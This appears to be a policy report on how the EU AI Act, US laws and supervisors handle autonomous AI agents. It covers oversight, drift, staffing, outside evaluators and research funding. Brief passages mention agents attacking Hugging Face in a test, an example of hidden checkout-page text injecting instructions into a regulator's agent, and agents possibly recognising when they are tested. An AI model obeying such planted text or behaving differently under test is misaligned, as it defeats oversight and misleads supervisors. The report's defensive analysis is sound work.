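Financial regulators have begun to question whether a person should approve each decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggest that retaining overall accountability is more important. The Bank is also considering controls that don't depend on individual approvals, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Stopping a trading agent raises a version of the safe-state problem, because the agent still holds whatever it had bought.

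There is a strong case against requiring approval for every action in fast, routine work, because it takes many employees and they soon stop reading what they approve. Gardhouse and colleagues note that close oversight can also remove the main benefit of an agent, which is that it works by itself. Making a manager answer for the agent's mistakes gives the manager a good reason to install limits and monitors, but a manager who only has to explain a payment afterwards does not stop it from being made.

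Human approval makes most sense for decisions that other controls don't cover. A spending limit and a short delay can reduce losses from the claims agent's wrong payments, but they do nothing about wrongful refusals. The insurer could therefore let the agent pay claims by itself and require an employee to confirm every refusal. If the agent proposed refusing one claim in ten on the day of the storm, confirming the refusals would take one employee, instead of the ten needed to confirm every decision.

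## Amending the law

An insurer can choose to have an employee confirm every refusal, but the AI Act does not require it. A supervisor who wants all insurers to do this therefore needs a new rule. The European Commission could recommend the practice in guidance within months, but insurers could ignore it. Amending the Act to require it would bind them all, but the European Parliament and the national governments would have to agree first.

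### Choosing the instrument

EU law offers five main instruments for a change of this kind.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The Commission or a national authority | Usually months | Not binding, though supervisors tend to follow it |
| Harmonised standard | Committees of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Years: the Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023 | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of compliance |
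| Common specification | The Commission, if standardisation fails | Has to wait for that failure | A firm must follow it or justify an equivalent |
| Delegated act | The Commission, within limits that the Act sets | Drafting, then three to six months for Parliament or governments to object | Binding |
| Amendment | Parliament and governments, on a Commission proposal | Eight months for the latest, over three years for the Act itself | Binding |

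The standards have taken longer than amending the law did. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force 250 days later. But it mostly postponed or lightened duties, and everyone involved was working to beat the original deadline of 2 August 2026. An amendment that added duties would have more opponents and probably no such deadline.

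The standards were far from finished at the start of 2026. Nannini and colleagues list seven main ones, and only the one on quality management had completed its public consultation by January. The risk management standard alone had more than 400 outstanding requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of the year, partly by publishing the most delayed drafts straight after a positive vote. A finished standard gives no presumption of compliance until it is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

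Standards also depend on who writes them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the committee's members come largely from industry, and academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. Its standard on accuracy offers metrics but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. An engineer can reasonably leave the threshold open, because the acceptable error rate differs between a film recommendation and a health insurance premium, but the provider then decides what is accurate enough.

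Gardhouse and Oueslati would close most of the gaps for agents without amending the Act. They want the standards to explain how people can oversee an autonomous agent and how a provider should manage personal data that the agent gathers continuously. For the most capable models, they want the AI Office to issue guidance on which uses in agents a model provider should foresee, and whether the provider is responsible for harm that arises only when agents interact. This approach is sensible where the Act already imposes a duty that firms don't know how to fulfil. But a standard or guideline cannot create a duty, and neither can Singapore's framework for agents, which is guidance for firms.

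The Commission can go a little further with delegated acts. Article 7 of the Act lets it add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within the eight existing areas and carry a comparable risk. When judging the risk, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. Health insurance claims look like a good candidate because one of the areas is access to essential services. Household insurance would be harder to fit in. Legislators would need to amend the Act to give the claims agent's provider or the insurer new duties outside those areas.

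### Three changes to one agent

A substantial modification calls for a new assessment only if the system is high-risk. Suppose, then, that the claims agent also sets health insurance premiums and that its provider has taken it through a conformity assessment. Three things happen in the following year:

- The agent keeps notes from one case to the next, and these gradually lead it to charge more to applicants who leave optional questions blank.
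- The insurer connects a tool that supplies data from customers' fitness trackers.
- The laboratory replaces the model with a newer version.

Each may or may not meet the legal test, depending on whether the provider foresaw it and whether it affects compliance or the agent's purpose.

| Change | Probably no new assessment | Probably a new assessment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference | The provider tested the memory and set limits on its effects | Premiums move outside those limits | The change has no date |
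| New tool | The tool was in the catalogue that the provider assessed | It brings in data or actions that nobody assessed | A provider may list every tool it can think of |
| New model | The provider planned for replacements, and this one passes the same tests | Accuracy gets worse, or nobody checks | The laboratory chooses the timing |

The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general handbook on product law, has a similar test for software updates. An updated product counts as new if the update changes the original functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, if it changes the hazard or increases the risk, and if someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test suits discrete updates, not agents that change continuously. They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

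The new tool and the new model each arrive on a particular day, so a provider can test the agent before and after. Only the learned preference has no clear date, and the provider could give it one by having the agent work from a fixed copy of its notes. Once a month, the provider would test an updated copy and release it like any other software update. The agent would learn more slowly, which seems a reasonable trade-off in health insurance.

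Requiring a full reassessment after every change would be a mistake. With monthly model updates, even the 2,995-run reliability test described earlier would cost about $180,000 a year at $5 a run, excluding grading. To avoid that cost, a provider might put off security fixes. Bristows suggests that the provider treat the first assessment as a baseline and keep comparing the live system with it. A standard could build on this by requiring a smaller fixed test after each change, and a new assessment only if the results fell outside limits the provider declared at the start.

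### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider may not lawfully put a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the market, because the provider cannot show that it meets several requirements. A provider that cannot tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation does not know whether the agent in use is still the one it assessed. It therefore cannot show that the declared accuracy still holds, that the logs could be used to find the cause of a fault, or that the people overseeing the agent know what to look for.

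Their April 2026 paper presents this as the law at the time. Since the Digital Omnibus, it is better read as a forecast of the law once the high-risk duties begin.

The argument holds for an agent whose memory nobody can reconstruct, but it depends heavily on what counts as "untraceable". The paper recommends regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, continuous comparison with the assessed baseline, automatic alarms, and a written procedure for deciding when a change is substantial. An agent with all of these is traceable in most respects. The main exception is the model when the laboratory runs it on its own computers, because the software firm cannot take a snapshot of it and has to rely on the laboratory to keep old versions. The paper adds that no published method can yet provide the evidence of drift that the Act would require for groups of agents, so even a conscientious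 provider might fail to provide it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI in regulated products. The law firm Steptoe stresses that the Act's core requirements remain and that duties already in force still apply.

The new dates do more than delay the high-risk requirements, because the Act exempts many systems already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A software firm could sell its health-pricing agent to one insurer in November 2027 and to fifty more in 2028. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance,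 2 August 2030.

This rule works tolerably well for a machine that doesn't change. An agent's design, however, might stay the same while its memory changes how it treats customers. Replacing the model would presumably count as a significant change, but a learned preference probably would not. The rule also gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. Legislators could limit the damage by adding a final date for private systems too.

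Some of the other changes partly help with agents. When an insurer turns an ordinary agent into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known ways the agent fails, and give access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may make its system high-risk, and most software firms will surely put that in their contracts. The Commission must also issue guidelines on deployers' duties, and guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. That guidance replaces a binding template and could arrive only three months before the first high-risk duties start.

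European Union legislators reopened the AI Act when firms were already using agents widely, but the legislators' aim was to simplify it. They did not change the definition of a substantial modification or the list of high-risk uses, and they did not add oversight duties for deployers or a rule on emergency stops for agents.

### Suppliers of tools

The claims agent relies on an outside service to confirm power cuts. If that service started reporting cuts by region instead of by street, the agent would pay people whose freezers never lost power, even though its model and instructions had not changed. Most of the Act's duties do not apply to the company that runs the service, because it neither provides nor deploys the agent.

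Article 25(4) partly covers such companies. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any tool, service or component in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A software firm could use the agreement to make the laboratory keep old model versions, or to get a week's notice of changes to the power-cut data.

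This provision leaves several gaps for agents. It does not apply to the claims agent in its original, low-risk form. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. An agreement with the provider may not cover a tool that the insurer connects later, and will not cover a website that an agent finds for itself. The provision also requires suppliers to help the provider comply, but does not make them responsible for whether the data are correct.

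In finance, the EU's law on digital resilience, DORA, fills some of this gap through insurers' contracts with their technology suppliers. In other sectors, legislators could require suppliers to give notice of changes that may alter an agent's decisions. This would cost little for a company that already numbers its software versions. The duty should apply only to suppliers that market a tool for use by agents or have signed a contract for that purpose, because others, such as a weather service, may not know that agents use their tools.

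### Four possible amendments

**Classification.** The high-risk test depends on an agent's purpose, so an agent that can empty a bank account may fall outside it. Other safety laws do little to fill this gap. Nannini and colleagues find that the EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover standalone software, and that the Cyber Resilience Act deals with security rather than harm from normal operation. Legislators could add a few light duties for any software that uses AI to move money, delete other people's data or cancel a contract without a person approving each action. These duties might include keeping a basic record, setting a spending limit or its equivalent, and having a rehearsed way to stop the software.

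The claims agent already has most of this, so the extra work would take a few days. The best objection is that firms would avoid the duties by having an employee click "approve" a thousand times a day. Legislators could make this harder by basing the duties on the agent's technical permissions, whether or not someone approves each use of them. The law would then cover many harmless bookkeeping tools, so it would also need a minimum sum below which the duties don't apply.

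**Deployer duties.** The Act is vague about whether deployers must put human oversight into practice. An amendment could require deployers to carry out the provider's oversight measures, or to record why a different arrangement works as well. It could also require the test suggested earlier, which would be run in the deployer's own setting, cost $1,500 and take an employee about 25 hours to check.

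Providers might write excessive instructions to protect themselves from blame, such as keeping two trained employees on duty at all hours. Large insurers could negotiate, but small ones would have to accept these terms. Allowing deployers to justify an alternative would help. Insurers that use AI to price health or life policies must already assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, so legislators could add the test to that assessment instead of creating another procedure.

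**Investigation results.** No specific rule makes the provider of a high-risk system report what it finds after a serious incident. Legislators could copy the 60-day final report from the code for general-purpose models, and also require the provider to send a short warning to every other deployer of the same agent. The provider has to investigate anyway, so the extra work is mostly writing. A more serious problem is that the firm's lawyers will keep the report from being frank if frankness can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. A detailed account of a successful attack could also help the next attacker. The full report should therefore stay confidential, and the warning should describe the fix without the method of attack.

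**Access to records.** The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office order a firm to retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance. The AI Office has this power in addition to the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority, which suggests that national authorities have no equally explicit power. Because a national authority would normally supervise the claims agent, an amendment could give national authorities the same power. It could also extend retention orders to the laboratory's old model versions and the tool suppliers' logs.

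Storage would cost little. If each claim took up one megabyte, including the photograph of the receipt, 50,000 claims would fill 50 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Keeping an old model ready to run would cost more. Privacy is the strongest objection, since receipts and health details are safest once deleted. An authority should have to limit each order to particular claims and dates, and lift it when the investigation ends.

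Amendments should first give authorities access to firms' records. This costs little and does not depend on classifying agents correctly, and without it an authority cannot check whether firms fulfil their other duties. A new category of regulated software would take the longest to negotiate and be the easiest to get wrong.

### Rules for the largest developers

American states have instead based their laws on the developer's size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act (2025) also focuses on the largest developers and gives them 72 hours to report incidents.

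Size is easy to check, and a small firm can quickly tell that it is exempt. In the case of the claims agent, however, a law with a size threshold would cover only the laboratory. The software firm that wrote the agent's instructions and the insurer that set its payment limit would have no duties under the law, even if the agent refused many valid claims.

Three proposals in the US Congress also focus on frontier AI. None had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

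| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act would go further than EU law, which does not require providers to get a regulator's approval before they sell an AI system. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to agents. It would presumably help an organisation like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, because the victim could make a claim against the developer without first settling how the law classifies an agent. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

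The White House has relied on voluntary commitments, which it calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start without common standards to audit against. They could still find weaknesses that a company's own staff had missed. The reporting rules matter at least as much as the auditors' independence, because they would determine whether the public or a supervisor learned of those weaknesses.

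### The case against a law for agents

Legislators deliberately wrote the AI Act without a category for agents. Bristows points out that they chose a functional definition of an AI system to allow for changes in the technology. A special law for agents would have to define them. In early 2026 the international standards bodies were still revising their basic AI vocabulary to include such a definition, and a firm could design its product to fall just outside whatever definition legislators chose.

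Definitions also go out of date quickly. Legislators added general-purpose models to the Act late in the negotiations and left so much open that a code of practice had to supply the detail. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, noted in June 2026 that the length of software task AI models could complete had been doubling roughly every four months in 2024. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in the 16 months by which the Digital Omnibus postponed the first high-risk duties.

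Regular testing would also burden small firms more than large ones. Monthly reliability tests costing $180,000 a year would take 18 per cent of revenue at a firm with sales of $1 million, but only 0.018 per cent at one with sales of $1 billion. The Digital Omnibus extended some concessions, including simplified documentation, to firms with up to 749 employees, but simpler documentation does not reduce the cost of running tests. An insurer's customers also need as much protection from a small provider's mistakes as from a large one's.

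These are good reasons not to write an "AI Agents Act". They are weaker objections to the amendments on records and investigations, which don't need to define an agent. Even the light duties for software that moves money would depend on what the software is allowed to do, which is easier to check than whether it plans.

*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, makes a cautious case for reform from inside a regulator that had long favoured existing rules. Breeden said the present rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action. She was more tentative about changing the rules, saying that regulators "must keep asking" whether technology-neutral frameworks remain sufficient and that more sophisticated ones "may be needed". Others read the speech less tentatively. Seers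 (2026), reporting for Reuters, took it as a signal that agents need bespoke regulation, and the law firm Burges Salmon picked out the possibility of a framework designed for autonomous agents.

Her examples point towards changes in particular areas of financial law. In trading, she raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or halt trading if faulty models caused a crash. In payments, she asked how customers can safely authorise an agent to make many purchases, and who is liable when a purchase is wrong or fraudulent. The British government plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt. If a customer tells an agent to replace a broken fridge and it buys two, the law has to settle whether the customer authorised the second payment. Legislators can answer that in payments law, for any software that spends a customer's money, without having to define "agent".

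## Staffing and equipping the supervisor

The power to demand an agent's records is useful only if someone at the authority can interpret them. To supervise the claims agent, an authority needs lawyers to classify it, engineers to build a copy of the insurer's systems, security specialists to attack it, and people who know how to settle a claim. It also needs computing power, secure premises and access to a model owned by another company. The AI Office already has answers from model providers to check. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties.

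### What one assessment takes

The estimate below is for a national authority that has never tested an agent and gives the claims agent a full assessment. It assumes that all three firms cooperate, nobody goes to court, and staff grade the 2,995 reliability runs by hand at five minutes per run. It also assumes a working day of 7.5 hours and 200 days a year per employee for casework, after leave, training and meetings. Only the grading time (33 days) follows from these figures. The other entries are rough guesses, and the true total could easily be half or double the estimate.

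| Task | Technical staff (days) | Lawyers (days) | Insurance specialists (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the agent and identify the firms' roles | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Obtain records and build the test environment | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Write, run and grade the reliability tests | 20 | 0 | 45 |
| Attack the agent | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Check the logs, monitors and stop procedure | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Write the report and deal with the firms' replies | 12 | 13 | 5 |
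| Total | 110 | 30 | 60 |

The total is 200 days, or one person's working year, although one person is unlikely to have all the skills. The runs would cost about $15,000 at $5 each, much less than the staff time.

Assessing a second insurer's agent would take less work. Reusing most of the test environment might save 25 days, reusing the model answers 12, and letting software grade the clear-cut results 30, which leaves 133 days. Retesting for 20 days after every monthly model update would take 240 days a year, more than the first assessment. The provider should therefore run the routine retests, and the authority should repeat one occasionally.

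Randomly checking 50 of an insurer's claims each quarter takes about 17 hours a year, so the authority could do this for 90 insurers in the time one full assessment takes. These checks would help the authority choose which agents to assess in full, but they would not show whether an attacker can fool an agent or whether its stop button works.

### How many people the authorities have

In early 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 people at the AI Office, about 30 of them working on implementing the Act. He called for more than 200. Gardhouse and colleagues put the number at 125 in late 2025, against a goal of 140. The Office has since reached that goal. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told another member of the Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI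 safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

Press reports from the summer are harder to reconcile. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38. If all 38 had joined that unit, it would have had more than 70 people by the autumn. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, still gave about 40 in October. Most of the new staff may have joined other units or not yet started, or the 38 may have been the unit's existing staff.

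The independent experts who led the drafting of the code for general-purpose models thought the safety unit needed 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act needed 200. Eight think tanks later asked for an increase from 36 to 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders. If the AI Office is short of people, no national authority can step in, because the Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

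Gardhouse and colleagues compare the Office with METR, which employs 30 people and works almost exclusively on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. The comparison is rough, since the Office can make providers do much of the testing. But the Office has to cover many risks that METR does not study. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the Office.

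At national level, a German draft law from September 2025 planned 100 posts. National authorities will also have to run a sandbox and a help desk, so not all of these posts could go to full assessments. If a third did, the authority could complete about 33 assessments a year. Smaller countries may have far fewer people. Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites an early Commission estimate of between 1 and 25 extra staff per member state. An authority with one extra employee could do little more than read documentation.

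### Why posts stay empty

Gardhouse and colleagues compare base pay for senior technical staff.

| Employer | Base pay a year |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The company figures come from websites where employees report their own salaries, and they exclude shares. Base pay also understates what some EU officials take home, because they pay EU tax instead of national income tax and may receive allowances. Even so, the highest-paid specialist at the AI Office earns less than the lowest-paid specialist at AISI.

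The pay gap with AISI is specific to engineers. The AI Office pays lawyers and policy staff the same $52,000 to $109,000, while AISI offers $58,000 to $101,000 for legal roles and $49,000 to $74,000 for policy roles. The Office can compete with AISI for lawyers, but not for engineers, who would do more than half the work in the estimate above. Paying 40 technical specialists $70,000 more each would roughly match AISI and cost $2.8 million a year. The Commission's employment rules are probably a bigger obstacle than the money. Gardhouse and colleagues also blame slow recruitment, internal administrative requirements and pressure to balance the number of staff from each member state.

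Adding posts is also politically difficult. The European Commission wants 2,500 additional staff in the first three years of the EU's next long-term budget, partly because it lacks experts in AI and IT security (heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*). Nine governments want it to drop the plan, which would cost an estimated €1.4 billion over seven years (The Brussels Times' *Nine EU countries urge Commission to scrap plan*). That is about €80,000 per post per year. At that rate, expanding the safety unit from 40 people to 100 would cost €4.8 million a year, so the unit could grow even if governments rejected most of the 2,500 posts.

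Hiring from industry creates a conflict of interest. An engineer hired from an AI company may still own its shares, and one who hopes to return has a reason not to upset it. The authority can require new staff to sell the shares, keep them off their former employer's cases, and make them wait before joining a company they assessed. Each condition makes a badly paid post even less attractive, which is another reason to raise the pay.

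### Computing power and secure access

The authority needs little computing power of its own to test an agent like the claims agent. Tests of the most capable models need more, partly because a model can fail with a small token budget at a task it could do with a larger one. The authority could still afford to buy these runs. Testing ten models on ten simulated networks, with 12 runs per model on each network at $168 per run, would cost about $200,000, slightly more than the cost of one senior specialist at AISI.

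An ordinary customer account is not enough for some of these tests. Testers may need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. They may also need "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. If someone stole the model from the authority's computers, the authority would have created a greater danger than many of those it was testing for. Gardhouse and colleagues consider commercial cloud services potentially problematic for such work. Several large cloud companies also develop AI models, so the AI Office could end up testing a model on a competitor's machines, or on the developer's own.

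AISI has dedicated, priority access to Britain's national supercomputers. Gardhouse and colleagues found no comparable arrangement for the AI Office, and the AI Act doesn't clearly explain how the Office should get one. But the Office, unlike AISI, can legally demand access to a model. The EU already co-owns several supercomputers, so the quickest remedy would be to reserve part of one for the Office and isolate that part from other users. The Office would also need engineers to run it and security staff to guard it, and it already struggles to hire such specialists.

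### Sharing specialists

In the estimate, attacking one agent takes 30 days. If each of the 27 member states assessed three agents a year, each would need a security specialist for 90 days, less than half a post. Together they would need 2,430 days, or about 12 full-time people. Sharing these specialists would be cheaper than 27 authorities competing for one each, and the specialists would improve with practice.

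Poland's planned AI authority, KRiBSI, is an attempt to share expertise within one country. It would bring representatives of the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators into one decision-making body. Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* describes such centralisation as a way to manage scarce specialists. The Ministry of Digital Affairs originally wanted a fully independent agency, but the think tank interface reports that the finance ministry objected to the cost. Under a draft from February 2026, KRiBSI would remain the official authority, but a unit inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs would do the daily enforcement work.

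*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest ratings to bodies whose independence is guaranteed by law and whose funding is substantial, ring-fenced and long-term. The Polish draft would score poorly on that scale, because a minister could weaken an investigation by moving staff to other work, without overruling the authority. A testing institute without enforcement powers can have the same weakness. In November 2026, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) described the American centre as moving closer to the White House while it had no leader.

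A central European agency would pool specialists from all the member states. *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* (Pavlidis) asks whether the EU still needs one now that it has the AI Office, and explores how an agency could make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and help with international cooperation. Experience with data protection law supports the idea. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority received many of the most important cases. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2021 that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved (cited in Siegmann and Anderljung).

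An agency could also be more independent than the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission lists promoting AI innovation among the Office's tasks, alongside enforcement, and its commissioners also have to consider trade and competitiveness. But an agency would need new legislation and several years to recruit staff, and companies and foreign governments could focus their lobbying on a single body. It would also know less than a national insurance supervisor about how local insurers handle claims.

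The better first step is to share the testing and leave decisions with the authorities that now make them. Under Article 84 of the original AI Act, the Commission must designate testing facilities to support national authorities. A team of a dozen attackers there could serve all 27 countries without waiting for an agency to be set up. National authorities should be able to request a test directly and should receive the full results, even if the Commission would rather avoid a dispute with the company.

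### Paying outside evaluators

An authority can also hire a specialist firm, as the FCA did with Advai for its live tests. Such firms can pay market salaries and move staff between countries, and an authority can hire one for a month instead of creating a permanent post. Accreditation, in which a recognised body checks a firm's competence and procedures, would help the authority choose one.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the law might have to require the major AI providers to do the analysis themselves, because the necessary expertise may exist only among their staff. That may be true of the expertise needed to research how a new model works, but METR and AISI show that skilled testers also work elsewhere. The main objection, made in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), is that more documentation from a process the provider controls does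 not necessarily provide independent verification.

Outside evaluators have their own conflict of interest. An evaluator that the provider chooses and pays may lose its next contract if it is strict. Even a non-profit evaluator that takes no fee may depend on AI companies for early access to their models. The auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord could face similar pressure. A supervisor could reduce this pressure by charging providers a levy, choosing the evaluator, and barring the evaluator from selling the provider other services for two years.

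The supervisor should also recheck some of the evaluator's grading. If the evaluator had graded 5 per cent of the runs wrongly, a random recheck of 59 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, and would take about five hours. The supervisor still needs a few engineers of its own who can set the test, understand the report and reject it, because otherwise the evaluator would in practice decide whether the agent passes.

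### Regulators' own agents

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority already uses agentic AI to look for drip pricing, in which a seller adds compulsory fees during checkout. An agent suits this job because it can go through a purchase and compare the final price with the advertised one. The DRCF expects such tools to allow checks on a scale human inspectors could never manage.

The FCA is exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale financial markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). It also plans to use generative AI to sort information from firms and speed up authorisations. It regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering alone. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports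 that authorities elsewhere use AI to monitor financial exposures and communications.

The published figures on the two British projects cover workload but not accuracy. Readers can see why the FCA wants help with a billion rows a day, but they can't tell how many cases of market abuse the agent would find or how many honest traders it would flag. Both regulators could publish error rates without revealing how their tools choose targets.

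### Testing the supervisor's tools

Suppose an agent checks 10,000 online shops for drip pricing and flags 500. Inspectors look at 100 of those and confirm 80, so about 400 of the 500 are probably real. Inspectors also have to sample the 9,500 shops the agent passed, as with an insurer's monitor. If they check 300 of these at random and find drip pricing at three, the agent probably missed about 95 cases and caught about 81 per cent of the total. Allowing for chance in the sample of 300, the true figure could be between 59 and 95 per cent.

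These random inspections need to continue after launch. If inspectors visit only the shops that the agent flags, they will find only the kinds of drip pricing it already recognises, and any later version that learns from their findings will miss the other kinds too. The authority should also have experienced inspectors check some of the same shops without seeing the agent's results, because an agent that catches 81 per cent may still catch more than the people it helps.

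Prompt injection is a particular danger for these tools because regulated firms write much of what the tools read. A shop could hide text on its checkout page telling the regulator's agent that all fees are optional. The regulator should test the agent with such text before relying on it, and compare what the agent reads with what a customer sees.

A supervisor that checks an AI company's reports with that company's own model faces the problem of shared weaknesses here too. Using another developer's model would help somewhat, but it could mean sending confidential records to a competitor. The authority can avoid both problems by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, though that model may be less capable than the best commercial ones.

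An advisory group on the future of the European Commission's civil service recommended AI sandbox pilots in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). The AI Office would be a good volunteer. It could begin by having an agent sort incoming complaints while staff still read every one. It could let the agent set priorities only after the agent had sorted several hundred complaints without missing an urgent one. People who have checked the evidence themselves should still decide whether to open a case or impose a fine, and a firm that appeals should have access to the agent's logs.

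## Funding the research that supervision lacks

An authority can hire engineers to test the claims agent thousands of times, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had recognised that it was being tested, because nobody has a reliable method for that yet. Research might fill gaps of this kind. It is a poor way to fill most others, because a study can take years and may produce a paper that no supervisor can use.

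### Designing a research programme

A public funder can reduce that risk by working through five steps before it invites applications:

1. Name the supervisory decision that the result would change. A good check is to draft the letter that the supervisor would send the insurer after each possible result. If the letters are identical, the study may be good science but it won't help supervision.
2. Ask whether a rule or more staff would be enough. If investigators can't rerun disputed claims because the laboratory deleted the old model, they need a duty to keep old models, and a study would add nothing.
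3. Choose the form of funding: a grant, a tender, an in-house laboratory or a prize.
4. Get access to the necessary agents, models and records in writing before paying anyone.
5. Require an output that the supervisor can use, such as a test procedure with a pass mark, working software or a list of fields to log. Someone at the authority should try it out before the funder makes the final payment.

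The next four parts apply the first two steps to gaps that came up in testing, monitoring and stopping the claims agent. The pass marks in them are illustrative.

### Estimating rare failures from few runs

Before an agent acts without approval, a supervisor wants to know how often it will fail badly. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes almost 3,000 test runs without a serious failure, and measuring a rate that low takes many more. For the claims agent, a lower payment limit can prevent much of the harm. Research matters more for an agent that could shut down a hospital's computers, because a single failure may be unacceptable.

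One candidate is splitting, a method that physicists developed around 1950 to estimate the small chance that a particle gets through thick shielding. The tester breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose the claims agent accepts one doctored receipt in ten, skips the comparison with earlier claims in a tenth of those cases, and pays in a tenth of those. The failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Whenever the agent completes a stage, the tester saves a copy of the run and starts new runs from that point.

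With N runs at each of k stages, and a probability p of getting through each stage, the standard error is roughly √(k(1 − p)/(Np)) of the estimated rate. For three stages with 1,000 runs each, that is about 16 per cent. Ordinary testing would need about 37,000 runs for the same precision. At $5 a run, ordinary testing would cost $185,000 and splitting at most $15,000. The formula somewhat understates the error because it treats the restarted runs as independent, although about ten of them share each starting point. Splitting also misses any failure that doesn't pass through the stages the tester chose.

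Researchers could check the method on 20 small agents that fail about once in 1,000 runs and cost one cent a run. They could measure each agent's failure rate to within about 20 per cent by running it 100,000 times, which would cost $20,000 for all 20. They would then estimate the same rates by splitting. If the 95 per cent margins of those estimates contained the measured rate for at least 17 of the 20 agents, a supervisor could start accepting 3,000 short runs from providers that can't afford 37,000 full ones.

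### Testing interacting agents

If nine insurers use pricing agents and a tenth wants to introduce one, the supervisor has to decide whether to demand changes to an agent that behaves well on its own. A rule limiting how often prices may change would slow a runaway price spiral, even if nobody yet understood the spiral. But it would do little about agents that quietly keep prices high, as they did in the simulated markets described earlier.

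Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so regulators need to know whether tests of pairs predict what larger groups will do. A study could test all 45 pairs and all 120 groups of three. Pair tests would be good enough to screen a market if they flagged nine-tenths of the groups that ended up with high prices and no more than a tenth of the others. A clear failure would also be useful, because supervisors could then focus on watching real prices instead of relying on pair tests.

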